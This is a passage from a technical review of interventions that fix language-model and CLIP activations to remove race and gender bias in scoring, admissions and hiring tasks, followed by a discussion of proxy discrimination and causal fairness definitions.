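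Rushing and Nanda recommend either not using zeros as replacement values, because zeros change the vector's length most, or keeping the divisor at its original value. Keeping the original divisor helps a researcher measure what a head does, but it is unsuitable for removing an attribute. The original length may depend on the applicant's name, so reusing it would open a new path from the name to the score. Using the same divisor for every applicant would avoid this.

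Layers also counteract one another without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. A site may therefore hold information about the attribute that the next layer would have removed anyway, and intervening there would change little. When the researchers removed a layer's contribution entirely, the next layer sometimes added to the same direction instead of opposing it. They caution that such an extreme change puts the model in a state it never reaches in normal use.

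### Redundant representations of race and gender

Evidence from medical prompts suggests that intervening at one site may be enough for gender but not for race. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo-7B-Instruct to describe imaginary patients with a given disease, and copied in feed-forward activations from sentences such as "The patient is Male". For two diseases that the model associated with women, they copied the activations into layer 18 at the last token of the disease's name. When they at least doubled the activations, every patient the model described was male.

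Race depended on several tokens and on both early and middle layers (4 and 18 to 20). Changing one layer had less effect for race than for gender, and changing up to 11 neighbouring layers together worked better. These experiments show where a researcher can insert an attribute, but not that the model's own signal passes only through those places. Holding layer 18 fixed might therefore not remove even the effect of gender.

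The network may also process explicit and indirect cues through different neurons. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, compared clinical notes that state a patient's race with notes that only hint at it, for example by mentioning a country or the need for an interpreter. For each kind of note, they trained a classifier and looked for neurons in the last four layers whose output aligned with that classifier. The two sets of neurons overlapped only partly. Neurons for explicit mentions corresponded to words such as "Asian" and "African", and those for indirect cues corresponded to words such as "Vietnam" and "Caribbean".

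Hu and colleagues then asked three models to guess patients' race from the indirect notes. Llama 3.1 8B classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Setting the neurons for explicit mentions to strongly negative values eliminated each model's most common error in the cases tested, while setting those for indirect cues the same way left some of these errors. Hu and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network partly compensated. But the comparison favours the neurons for explicit mentions, because the task was to name a race and those neurons help produce the names of races. The result could be different for a hiring decision, which doesn't require naming a race.

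Other researchers find that bias is concentrated but not stable. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) examines the connections between components in GPT-2 and Llama 2. Certain connections and layers accounted for most of the bias, but the important connections changed with the wording, the grammar and further training. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) tests for concentration by keeping only the K most important connections and calculating

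Δ = |bias of the full model − bias with only those K connections|

A small Δ shows that these connections are enough to produce the bias, but not that the bias would disappear without them. In the max example, keeping only the connection through A₁ gives Δ = 0, even though cutting that connection leaves the bias intact. To find out whether cutting the K connections would remove the bias, a researcher needs the reverse test, which removes them and keeps all the others.

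### How to test a cut

An engineer can check a proposed set of fixed sites as follows.

1. Build counterfactual pairs and record both scores and both decisions for each pair before the intervention. The pairs should cover names, pronouns, colleges, hobbies and any other cue that the edit is meant to block.
2. Fix the sites and run the same pairs again. Measure the gap in the score or log odds for each pair, and count how many decisions still differ. Check also that better qualifications still raise the score.
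3. If a gap remains, find the sites that carry it.
4. Fix those sites too, then repeat the whole test, because the new edit may cause later components to respond differently.
5. Repeat it on new wordings and on cues that played no part in choosing the sites.

The check on qualifications in step 2 guards against a false success. When Nguyen and Tan applied their race subspace to the same admissions task with the applicant's details in a bulleted list, the bias score fell from 9.50 to 3.11. But the acceptance rate also fell, from about 41% to 4%, and a model that rejects nearly everyone can't treat groups very differently.

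For step 3, let x₀ and x₁ be a pair and Nᵥ the network with its sites already fixed. Run Nᵥ on x₀, but copy in the activations at some other site Z from its run on x₁. The share of the remaining gap that Z carries is

[Nᵥ(x₀, with Z from x₁) − Nᵥ(x₀)] / [Nᵥ(x₁) − Nᵥ(x₀)]

Copying all positions at one layer always accounts for 100% of the gap, because later layers receive no other input. The engineer can then try smaller groups of positions. In the scorer with four contributions, fixing the last position at layer 10 leaves a gap of 0.5. Copying the name's position at that layer changes the score by 0.3, or 60% of the gap, and copying the last position accounts for the other 40%.

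The shares may not add up to 100% in a network with duplicate copies or interactions, so it is also worth running the reverse test, in which the network processes x₁ while Z keeps its value from x₀. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) identifies candidates with less computation by comparing neurons' activations on prompts that differ in one demographic attribute, but these candidates still need a causal test.

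Testing new wordings matters because a model can pass one test and fail a slightly more realistic one. Karvonen and Marks found that adding details such as a company's culture or a selective hiring policy brought back gaps of up to 12% in models that had seemed fair. Results for one model are also a poor guide to another. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) reports that the size and pattern of demographic bias vary substantially between model families, model sizes and prompt formats.

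The engineer should also test other attributes, because a method that improves fairness for one can worsen it for another. In *Adaptive Fairness Improvement Based on Causality Analysis*, Zhang and Sun (2022) applied nine fairness-improving methods to small networks trained on tables of personal data. In 18 of 90 cases, the method widened the gap between groups. On income data, one method that adjusts predictions after training improved fairness between men and women by about 4% but worsened it between races by 20%.

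The number of pairs tested limits how low a rate of differing decisions the test can rule out. If 1% of all pairs still received different decisions, a random sample of 300 pairs would include none of them with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding no differences in 300 pairs is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1%, but only for applications like those in the sample.

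## Experiments on sentiment, pronouns, admissions and hiring

Researchers have tested fixed values on language models that score sentiment, choose pronouns, admit students and screen job applicants. Most edits narrowed the gap between groups, but they rarely closed it, and a few reversed it. The results varied with the fixed value, the model and the wording of the prompt.

### Sentiment scores in BERT

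Zur ran an early test on a version of BERT trained to score how much joy a text expresses. The test sentences came from the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which contains pairs such as "The man is happy" and "The woman is happy". BERT gave the male sentence the higher score in 90.4% of pairs, and the two scores differed by 3.82 on average.

Distributed alignment search found a site for gender with an interchange intervention accuracy of 87.7%. Zur then fixed the site at four values and compared the results with iterative nullspace projection. The last column of the table gives the correlation between BERT's scores and human ratings on a separate benchmark.

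| Version of BERT | Male sentence scored higher | Average gap | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.4% | 3.82 | 0.692 |
| Fixed at the male mean | 68.8% | 0.76 | 0.647 |
| Fixed at zero | 66.4% | 0.89 | 0.658 |
| Fixed at the average of the two means | 75.1% | 1.10 | 0.646 |
| Fixed at the female mean | 83.9% | 1.42 | 0.644 |
| Nullspace projection | 58.5% | 0.82 | 0.280 |

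Zur's argument predicts a gap of zero for every fixed value, but it assumes a perfect alignment, and an accuracy of 87.7% is well below that. The proof for realised values also requires that some actual sentence produces the chosen value, which may not be true of an average or a vector of zeros. Since the site no longer varied with the input, the remaining gap must have come from information about gender that bypassed the site.

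Zur suggests that the female mean did worst because it lies among the inputs for which the alignment fails. In the table, the gap is almost twice as large at the female mean (1.42) as at the male mean (0.76). If the later layers simply added the effect of the bypass to the effect of the site, the gap would be the same for every fixed value, so the site's value must influence how strongly the bypass affects the score. The gap at the average of the two means is 1.10, almost exactly halfway between the two gaps, so there is no sign of a pathway that opens only at the midpoint, like the one in the tent scorer.

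Zur calls the version fixed at zero unbiased, but it still scored the male sentence higher in two thirds of the pairs. The average gap may also exaggerate the improvement, because it would shrink if the edit merely squeezed all the scores closer together. This would not show up in the correlation with human ratings, which stays the same when every score is multiplied by the same positive number. It would also not change how often the male sentence scores higher, and that share improved much less than the gap did.

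The accuracy of 87.7% may overstate how well the site isolates gender, because Zur measured it on pairs of sentences that differ only in gender. If the site also held other information about the sentence, fixing the site would delete that information, which could explain part of the fall in correlation from 0.692 to about 0.65. Zur does not state how close two scores had to be to count as a match or mention a separate set of test pairs.

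Nullspace projection left a similar gap but lowered the scores far more. With the site fixed at zero, BERT would still have placed in the top 20 of more than 200 entries on the benchmark, down from the top ten. Zur does not report how many directions the projection removed, and removing fewer might have given a better result. Zur also proposed training the fixed value but gives no results for this.

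### Pronouns in GPT-2

In a second experiment, Zur had GPT-2 continue prompts such as "The doctor said that". To find a site for gender, Zur paired professions with opposite stereotypes, hoping that their other differences would average out. The alignment accuracy was 76%.

Zur compared the fixed values with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method that changes a network's weights to rewrite individual associations, such as the pronoun that goes with "doctor". Zur measured bias by the total effect used by Vig and colleagues, a proportional change in the ratio of two pronouns' probabilities. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

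| Version of GPT-2 | Total effect | Perplexity | "Underlying bias" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 244.4 | 15.69 | 0.47 |
| ROME | 34.6 | 14.82 | 0.60 |
| Fixed at zero | 8.3 | 14.80 | 0.90 |
| Fixed at the male mean | 8.7 | 14.80 | 0.93 |
| Fixed at the average of the two means | 12.8 | 14.80 | 0.90 |
| Fixed at the female mean | 16.5 | 14.80 | 0.93 |

The total effect fell by 93% to 97%, but these percentages overstate the improvement because the effect measures a change in a ratio. When the effect fell from 244.4 to 8.3, the ratio still became 9.3 times as large, compared with about 245 times before. On a logarithmic scale, that is a fall of about 59%.

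All four fixed values gave the same perplexity, which was lower than the original model's. Zur does not explain why the choice of value made no difference or why the edit should improve the model's predictions. The perplexity figures are therefore weak evidence that the edit was harmless.

The last column is also hard to interpret. Zur read 30 generated sentences and counted how often the pronoun referred to the person whose profession was in the prompt. In "The doctor said that she will recover quickly", for example, "she" is probably a patient, so the sentence does not show that the model no longer associates doctors with men. By this reasoning a high rate is desirable, yet Zur takes the rate of 0.90 as a sign that the underlying bias remains. The sample is also too small for fine comparisons, since the difference between 0.90 and 0.93 is one sentence.

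Even a pronoun that refers to the right person can be part of a stereotype. For example, the version edited with ROME wrote that a doctor "was promoted because she had a baby".

Holding gender constant can also remove information that the model should use. A model should continue "The actress said that" with "she", because "actress" implies it. *GKnow* (2026) reports evidence that stereotypical and factual gender share circuits (groups of connected components) in Llama and OLMo models. It hypothesises that individual neurons also mix the two, which would make it hard to disable one without the other.

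### Race in admissions and hiring

Nguyen and Tan studied racial bias in Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. They used the admissions task from the last section, which covered 20 universities, and a hiring task with 40 jobs, in which the profiles listed experience, a degree and referrals. They chose all the qualifications at random. Only the applicant's name signalled race, and they used 100 names for each of four groups.

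Their measure of bias, BiasScore, compares the decisions that one profile receives with names from each of the four groups:

BiasScore = 100 × the average over profiles of σ(four decisions)

where a decision is 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", and σ is the standard deviation. If all four decisions agree, σ is 0. If one differs from the other three, σ is √(1/4 × 3/4), or about 0.433, and if two differ from the other two, σ is 0.5. Gemma's BiasScore of 13.54 in admissions therefore means that between 27% and 31% of profiles got different decisions depending on the name.

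The researchers used distributed alignment search to find a race subspace at the last token. They trained it on pairs of applicants who differed in qualifications as well as name, so copying everything from one applicant to the other would not have been enough. They then either gave everyone in a batch the same average content in the subspace (averaging) or set that content to zero (projection). As a control, they averaged the entire activation vector. The table shows the results for Gemma, with acceptance rates in percent.

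| Task and edit | BiasScore | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, original | 13.54 | 58.00 | 49.75 | 51.75 | 62.00 |
| Admissions, averaging | 5.75 | 59.50 | 62.75 | 61.75 | 57.50 |
| Admissions, projection | 2.60 | 61.25 | 63.75 | 64.50 | 62.25 |
| Admissions, whole vector averaged | 11.94 | 56.50 | 48.00 | 52.50 | 61.25 |
| Hiring, original | 8.55 | 63.75 | 62.00 | 62.25 | 69.50 |
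| Hiring, averaging | 5.31 | 66.00 | 67.50 | 67.25 | 66.00 |
| Hiring, projection | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hiring, whole vector averaged | 29.30 | 44.50 | 37.25 | 47.00 | 33.50 |

Projection worked better than averaging in admissions, but in hiring it made Gemma reject everyone, which gives a perfect BiasScore of 0. Removing 500 random dimensions also made Gemma reject everyone in both tasks, so the rejections probably came from general damage to the model rather than from losing information about race. Nguyen and Tan conclude that averaging is more effective overall.

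White applicants originally had the highest admission rate and Black applicants the lowest. Averaging reversed that order but narrowed the spread.

The results for the whole vector suggest that much of the effect of race bypassed the edited position. When everyone in a batch has the same vector at the last token, any difference between them must come from information that later layers take from other positions. In admissions, the BiasScore was still 11.94, or 88% of its original value.

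Averaging only the race subspace reduced the bias more than averaging the whole vector, which is surprising because the whole vector includes the subspace. This could happen if the subspace and the rest of the vector have opposing effects. The admission rate for White applicants minus the rate for Black applicants was 12.25 points originally, −5.25 after averaging the subspace and 13.25 after averaging the whole vector. If the contributions simply add up, the subspace contributed 17.5 points, the rest of the vector −18.5, and other positions 13.25. The contributions to real decisions are unlikely to add up exactly, and Nguyen and Tan did not test this explanation.

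The subspace may also encode more than race. It has 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, while the mean activations of four groups can differ along at most three. If the subspace also encodes information about qualifications, averaging would remove that too. Nguyen and Tan report changes in the overall acceptance rate, but not whether better-qualified applicants still did better after the edit.

The results for LLaMA were weaker. In admissions, averaging reduced the BiasScore from 14.20 to 9.58 but reversed the order of Asian and White applicants. In hiring, it increased the BiasScore from 26.79 to 37.84. The hiring rate for Asian applicants fell from 83% to 20%, while the rate for White applicants rose from 50% to 85%. Projection again made the model reject everyone. Nguyen and Tan attribute these results to a weaker representation of race, since the best alignment accuracy in LLaMA was only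 72–74%, compared with 85% in Gemma.

Nguyen and Tan then applied Gemma's admissions subspace to other prompts. It transferred well to the hiring task, where averaging reduced the BiasScore from 7.28 to 2.67 and raised the acceptance rate by about four points. When the profile was a bulleted list, Gemma rejected nearly everyone after the edit, as described in the last section. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, the BiasScore fell from 22.32 to 4.83, but averaging the whole vector gave almost the same result (5.05), so finding the race subspace had no clear benefit here.

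Transfer was asymmetrical. A subspace trained on bulleted lists reduced the BiasScore on ordinary text from 10.94 to 6.44 with little change in the acceptance rate, but LLaMA's admissions subspace made the model accept every applicant in the hiring task.

### Midpoint editing in résumé screening

Karvonen and Marks edited four larger models: Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B, Gemma-3 27B and Mistral Small 24B. The models screened 111 real résumés for information technology jobs. Names and pronouns in the résumés signalled race and gender, and every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. In this simple setting, the average racial gap in interview rates was no more than two percentage points for any model.

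The gap grew when the researchers added realistic details to the prompt. One version described the culture at Meta. Another described General Motors and told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A third combined the Meta description with the anonymised résumés that named a historically Black or mostly White college.

The researchers calculated the race and gender directions for their midpoint edit from artificial decision scenarios, not from the résumés. The table gives the racial gap in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers indicate a gap in favour of Black applicants or the historically Black colleges. The last column shows the loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

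| Model | Meta: before, after | General Motors: before, after | College: before, after | MMLU loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1, −0.5 | 5.3, 0.5 | 2.3, 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3, 0.2 | 5.3, −0.6 | 7.6, −2.1 | 3.71 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8, 0.5 | 2.5, 0.0 | 2.6, 1.0 | 1.11 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6, −0.6 | 5.7, 0.2 | 7.6, −1.0 | 0.10 |

The college results are the strongest evidence that the edit generalises, because the résumés in that test contained no names. For Gemma-3 12B, though, the edit overcorrected, turning a 7.6-point gap in favour of the historically Black colleges into a 2.1-point gap in favour of the other colleges.

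Gender gaps were mostly smaller to begin with. The largest, for Mistral with the Meta description, fell from 6.8 to 2.4 points in favour of women. That 2.4-point gap was the largest average gap remaining in any test, which is why Karvonen and Marks describe the remaining bias as always below 2.5%.

That limit applies to averages over four instructions, in which gaps in opposite directions cancel, but an employer would use only one instruction. With the Meta description, the edited Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 points under another, but the average gap was only 0.7 points. In the college test, the same model favoured the mostly White colleges by 4.5 points under one instruction. With about 220 applications in each group, 4.5 points is only ten decisions, so some of this variation may be chance.

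The edit also changed how many people got interviews. With the Meta description, Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of White and 59% of Black applicants before the edit and 67% of both after it. Mistral accepted 34% and 46% before and 33% of both after. If the edit only gave everyone a value of race halfway between the groups, each model's new rate should have fallen between its original two. Gemma's rose above both and Mistral's fell just below both, so the edit must have affected something else as well, though Karvonen and Marks interpret such changes mainly as the correction of bias. In the simple setting, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

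### Why the results differ

The edits by Karvonen and Marks left smaller gaps than those by Zur or by Nguyen and Tan, but the three studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Zur | Nguyen and Tan | Karvonen and Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | BERT, GPT-2 | 2 and 3 billion parameters | 12 to 27 billion parameters |
| How they found the site | alignment search | alignment search | difference in means |
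| Where they edited | one layer | last token, one layer | all tokens, all layers |
| Size of the site | not reported | 500 or 1,000 dimensions | one direction per attribute |
| Fixed value | group means, their average, zero | batch average, zero | midpoint |
| Instruction against bias in the prompt | no | no | yes |
| Measure | gap in scores, total effect | decisions that differ | gap in acceptance rates |

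Editing every layer and position plausibly explains the better results, because it blocks routes that an edit at one position leaves open. The control in which Nguyen and Tan averaged the whole vector supports this. However, none of these studies compared the same edit at one layer and at all layers, so the benefit could also come from the larger models or the different directions.

How the researchers found the directions could explain why one edit transferred and the other often failed. Alignment search optimises a subspace for one task, and the subspace may pick up features of that task's wording. Averaging over many scenarios should remove such features. But Karvonen and Marks report no comparison with random directions, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the race and gender directions rather than from disturbing the model in general. They also did not test the edit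 without an instruction against bias.

The studies also measure different things. Acceptance rates can be nearly equal even when many individual decisions depend on race. LLaMA's original admission rates for the four groups differed by at most 5.5 points, but its BiasScore of 14.20 means that at least 28% of profiles got different decisions depending on the name. Karvonen and Marks found something similar in one test of an unedited Claude 4 Sonnet, where interview rates differed by 10 to 11 points but decisions changed on 63 résumés, more than half of the set.

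Karvonen and Marks do not report how many decisions still changed in the edited models, so their small gaps in acceptance rates do not show how close the models came to edit invariance.

### Attention heads in image and retrieval models

Researchers have also tried fixed values on CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, had CLIP classify 25,416 photographs of people into 42 professions. CLIP labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors.

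They looked for attention heads whose output for a profession resembled CLIP's representation of a gender. They chose four of the 384 heads, all in the last three layers, and replaced each head's output with its average over all images. The association between gender and the predicted profession, measured by Cramér's V (0 for no association and 1 for a perfect one), fell only 5%, from 0.381 to 0.362. Replacing the outputs of random heads in the same layers did not have a comparable effect on bias. Accuracy rose 0.42 points from 64.30%.

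The small reduction is understandable because the other 380 heads and all the feed-forward layers could still carry information about gender. The same method had weaker and less consistent effects on age bias. Yasser and colleagues chose the thresholds for selecting heads partly by how much bias the edit removed on the same images, so the reduction might be smaller on new images. They present the edit as a way to locate bias rather than remove it, because disabling a head can shift errors from one group to another.

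*Debiasing CLIP with Neural Interventions* replaces the output of selected attention heads with zeros or with typical values for a demographic group, at the position where CLIP collects information about the whole image. It reports significantly less gender and ethnicity bias in image search and classification, without a loss of performance. *Locate then Correct* also disables attention heads that rely on misleading cues, and it strengthens the features relevant to the task.

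An edit can look ineffective when the two versions of a test document differ in more than gender. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) studies networks that rank documents by their relevance to a query. Fixing selected heads at their mean output reduced the differences between gendered versions of a document, but when one version used a neutral term, the largest differences remained. The paper traces these cases to documents whose neutral term also appeared in the query, which made the neutral version a closer match to the query's wording. The edit had a more uniform effect when those documents were excluded.

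### Instructions to be fair

Telling a model to ignore race and gender is much easier than editing its activations, and it can be done without access to the model's weights. Nguyen and Tan tested six such instructions in their prompts. When they told Gemma not to discriminate by race, gender or religion, its BiasScore in admissions rose from 13.54 to 19.60. When they added that discrimination is illegal and unethical, the score rose to 23.07. Most of the other instructions made Gemma reject nearly everyone.

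LLaMA tended to fail in the opposite way. The basic instruction reduced its BiasScore in admissions from 14.20 to 0.87, but only because the model then accepted more than 99% of applicants. These are small models, and larger ones may follow such instructions better.

Karvonen and Marks found that instructions worked for larger models in simple settings but failed in realistic ones. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o also showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta. Asking for an explanation before the decision removed most of the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt included a demand for high standards. The explanations never mentioned race or gender, even when the decision changed with the applicant's identity, so reading them would not have revealed the bias. The researchers could not test their edit on these three models because it requires access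 to the activations.

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, repeated the test of a fairness instruction with 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format. They gave five models each résumé with 12 pairs of male and female names. Female names raised the overall rating by 0.162 points on a ten-point scale. An instruction to disregard the applicant's name and gender reduced this gap by only 0.023 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers tried only one wording of the instruction.

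### Removing names

Hoffstedde and colleagues also replaced each name with a placeholder, which reduced the effect of gender by 0.135 points out of 0.139. The design almost guaranteed this result, because the two versions of each résumé differed only in the name and became identical once it was replaced.

In the comparison, identical prompts received the same rating only 83% of the time, even though the researchers had set the models to be as consistent as possible. A test of edit invariance should therefore include repeated runs on the same input, so that engineers can tell random variation from an effect of the attribute.

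GPT-4o also refused to rate 42% of the résumés in which a placeholder replaced the name, so Hoffstedde and colleagues had to exclude the model from this comparison.

If the name is the only signal of gender, removing it is better than editing activations. Removal guarantees edit invariance, apart from random variation, without assumptions about the network, and an employer can use it with any model. But most résumés contain other signals. In the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues, the name, honorific and pronouns accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gender gap in the cases where the researchers could detect their effect. The rest came from gendered descriptions, which would remain if the employer removed only the name.

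The college test by Karvonen and Marks is the clearest case of an internal edit doing something that removing names could not, because the edit reduced the gaps on résumés that contained no names. An employer could also delete the colleges, but that would remove information about the applicant's education. Editing the race direction can keep that information, provided the direction does not encode it.

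## Whether a predictor cut off from the attribute is fair

Suppose an edit works perfectly, so the score no longer changes when an applicant's name, pronouns or college change. The employer may still reject most members of one group because of features that the attribute affected long before anyone applied. Zur concludes that such a predictor is fair. This follows only if every remaining effect of the attribute is acceptable, which an engineer cannot check by examining the network.

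### Proxies

A proxy is a feature that stands in for the attribute, such as a postcode in a segregated city. The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) describes a proxy as a variable that the attribute affects and that correlates with the attribute so closely that using it has almost the same impact as using the attribute.

Suppose two groups are equally large, and 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 live in the north of a city. A lender's network subtracts one point from the score of everyone in the north, so the average penalty is 0.8 points in group 1 and 0.2 in group 0. The network could have learned this penalty from records of past defaults without inferring anyone's group. Changing an applicant's name doesn't change the score, and the network has no internal variable for the group that an engineer could find and overwrite. Yet anyone who knows an applicant's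 postcode can guess their group correctly 80% of the time.

Setting the network's representation of the attribute to a fixed value can block the effect of a proxy that the network uses to infer the attribute. The models in Karvonen and Marks's experiment seem to have used colleges this way. However, it does not block the effect of postcode in the lender example.

Legal scholars also ask why a proxy predicts the outcome. According to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), Prince and Schwarcz reserve the term "proxy discrimination" for cases where a feature is predictive because of its association with a protected characteristic. Whether the postcode meets this test depends on why people in the north default more often, which is a fact about the city. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) finds that some definitions depend on statistical association, some on causal effects and some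 on intentions, and argues that the near-universal condemnation of proxy discrimination hides this disagreement.

### Intervening on the proxy

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, propose to intervene on proxies instead of on the attribute. It is hard to say what changing a person's race would involve, but easier to imagine changing a name or an address. A predictor R shows no proxy discrimination based on a proxy P if

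P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

for all values p and p′. The intervention takes place in a causal model of the world, so everything that the proxy affects changes with it. The definition compares whole distributions, so, like demographic parity, it can hold even if some individuals' scores would change.

Their linear example can be given numbers. Let A be 0 or 1, let P measure how disadvantaged a person's neighbourhood is, and let X be the person's school marks:

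P = A + N

X = V − A − 2P

N and V are background variables that A does not affect. Each step of disadvantage costs two marks, and people with A = 1 lose one more mark for other reasons. Consider a predictor R = X + λP. If P is set to p, the score becomes

R = V − A + (λ − 2)p

and this is independent of p only if λ = 2. The predictor must therefore receive the proxy and use it to add back the lost marks.

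If an engineer holds the network's internal value for the neighbourhood constant, the score becomes X plus a constant, and a move to a worse neighbourhood still lowers the score by two points through the marks. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that ignoring a proxy is enough when it affects none of the other features, but here the proxy, neighbourhood, affects the marks.

Ordinary regression would also give the wrong correction. If N is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the groups are equally large, regressing X on P gives a slope of −2.5 instead of −2, because the regression attributes to the neighbourhood part of the mark that people with A = 1 lose for other reasons. Using X + 2.5P would reward people for living in a worse area. The engineer needs a causal model to find the right correction.

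### Blocking only the unfair paths

Removing the proxy's influence leaves the direct path from A to the marks open. Kilbertus and colleagues call this the benevolent viewpoint, in which any influence of the attribute is allowed unless it passes through a proxy. From the sceptical viewpoint, every path is suspect unless it passes through a "resolving variable", which depends on the attribute in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. In the Berkeley admissions case, the choice of department could be such a variable.

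Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, let the designer decide which causal paths from the sensitive attribute to the decision are unfair. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the attribute been different along only those paths. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) notes that this is the same as counterfactual fairness if the designer counts every path as unfair.

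To correct a score, Chiappa and Gillam use the same three steps as counterfactual fairness (abduction, action and prediction), but set the attribute to a baseline value only on the unfair links. In a linear model, this subtracts the attribute's effect along the unfair paths. In the example, the path from A through the neighbourhood to the marks has effect 1 × (−2) = −2. If this is the only unfair path, the corrected score is X + 2A. If the direct path is also unfair, the corrected score is X + 3A.

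The table applies these rules to four people with the same background value, V = 8. The network scores people by their marks X. Holding A constant does not change the scores because the network does not use A.

| A | Neighbourhood P | Marks X, with A held constant | No proxy discrimination, X + 2P | Neighbourhood path blocked, X + 2A | All paths blocked, X + 3A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
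| 0 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The proxy rule compensates everyone who lives in a poor neighbourhood, whatever their group. The path-specific rule compensates people only for the extra disadvantage that comes from their group, so the person in the second row gets no compensation. Chiappa and Gillam see this as an advantage because they consider the rest of the variation legitimate information, and they criticise the proxy rule for discarding it. Their objection is weaker if living in a poor neighbourhood is itself an unfair reason for a low score.

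The two path-specific corrections and the proxy rule need information that a fixed-value intervention may remove. X + 2A and X + 3A require the attribute itself. Kilbertus and colleagues make the same point about resolving variables. A predictor without access to the attribute cannot, in general, remove the attribute's unjustified influence while keeping the influence that people accept.

Chiappa and Gillam tested their method on records of 4,526 Berkeley applicants, after altering the data so that admissions discriminated directly against women. A predictor using both sex and department was 71.6% accurate, and one using only department was 67.9% accurate. Their corrected predictor was 67.1% accurate, so it lost little of the information it was meant to keep.

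Correcting a predictor for unfair causal paths can fail even when the designer has decided which paths are unfair. One experiment on the Adult income data blocked the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status. The correction works only if the inferred background variables are independent of sex, so training included a penalty for dependence. After 15,000 training steps, accuracy was 82.7% without the correction and 79.4% with it. After 20,000 steps, the corrected predictor was 74.0% accurate, no better than a dummy classifier.

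### Who decides which paths are unfair

Kilbertus and colleagues say that a proxy is a variable "we choose to label as a proxy". They prove that no amount of data on the attribute, features and outcomes can generally replace causal assumptions. In their first scenario, the attribute A affects a feature X₁, which affects the outcome, and a second feature X₂ equals X₁ − A. In their second scenario, A affects the outcome, the outcome affects X₂, and X₁ equals A + X₂. The variables have the same joint distribution in both scenarios, and the best predictor always equals X₁. If people accept the attribute's influence through X₁, this predictor is acceptable in the first scenario but not in the second, where it depends on A and X₂ by paths that avoid X₁.

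Researchers can help to establish which causal paths exist, but whether a path is unfair is a moral and legal question. An employer or university has to answer it within the law and defend the answer to the people it affects. Legislators and courts may already have answered part of it. An engineer who fixes the attribute's value and calls the result fair has also judged, usually without saying so, that the path through the network's representation of the attribute is unfair and that every path through the applicant's other features is acceptable.

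Correcting a score also leaves its causes in place. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018) concede in *Causal Interventions for Fairness* that a counterfactually fair predictor addresses injustice in the world only indirectly, and instead study how to allocate resources. In one example, a city can subsidise one of two people, one from a minority and one from the majority, to move to a better-connected neighbourhood. Because of discrimination, the move would raise the minority person's ten-year income by $100,000 and the majority person's by $150,000. To maximise total income, the city would choose the majority person. If it forbids any choice that lets someone gain $50,000 or more from belonging to a group, it chooses the minority person.

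### When outcomes differ between groups

Making a network's representation independent of the attribute does more than cut one path, and it guarantees demographic parity. But if the outcome really is more common in one group, parity forces the predictor to make mistakes. Let π₀ and π₁ be the shares of the two groups with a positive outcome, e₀ and e₁ the groups' error rates, and q the rate of positive predictions, which parity makes equal. Each error changes the number of positives by at most one, so eₐ is at least |πₐ − q|. Therefore

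e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − q| + |q − π₁| ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

If 30% of one group and 10% of the other have a disease, a predictor that flags the same share of each group must have error rates that add up to at least 20 percentage points. All of that error can fall on one group. For example, a predictor that flags 10% of each group can be perfect for the healthier group while missing two thirds of the patients in the other.

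In September 2026, Parikh and colleagues compared ordinary training with two kinds of invariance on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. Under marginal invariance, the representation has the same distribution in every group, which guarantees demographic parity. Class-conditional invariance requires the same distribution only among people with the same outcome, and it guarantees equalized odds instead.

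The table shows three of the seven tasks. The researchers removed half of the positive cases from the group with fewer positives to make the groups' base rates differ more. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Training | AUROC | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | ordinary | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
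| Adult income | marginal invariance | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Adult income | class-conditional invariance | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census | ordinary | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Dutch census | marginal invariance | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Dutch census | class-conditional invariance | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
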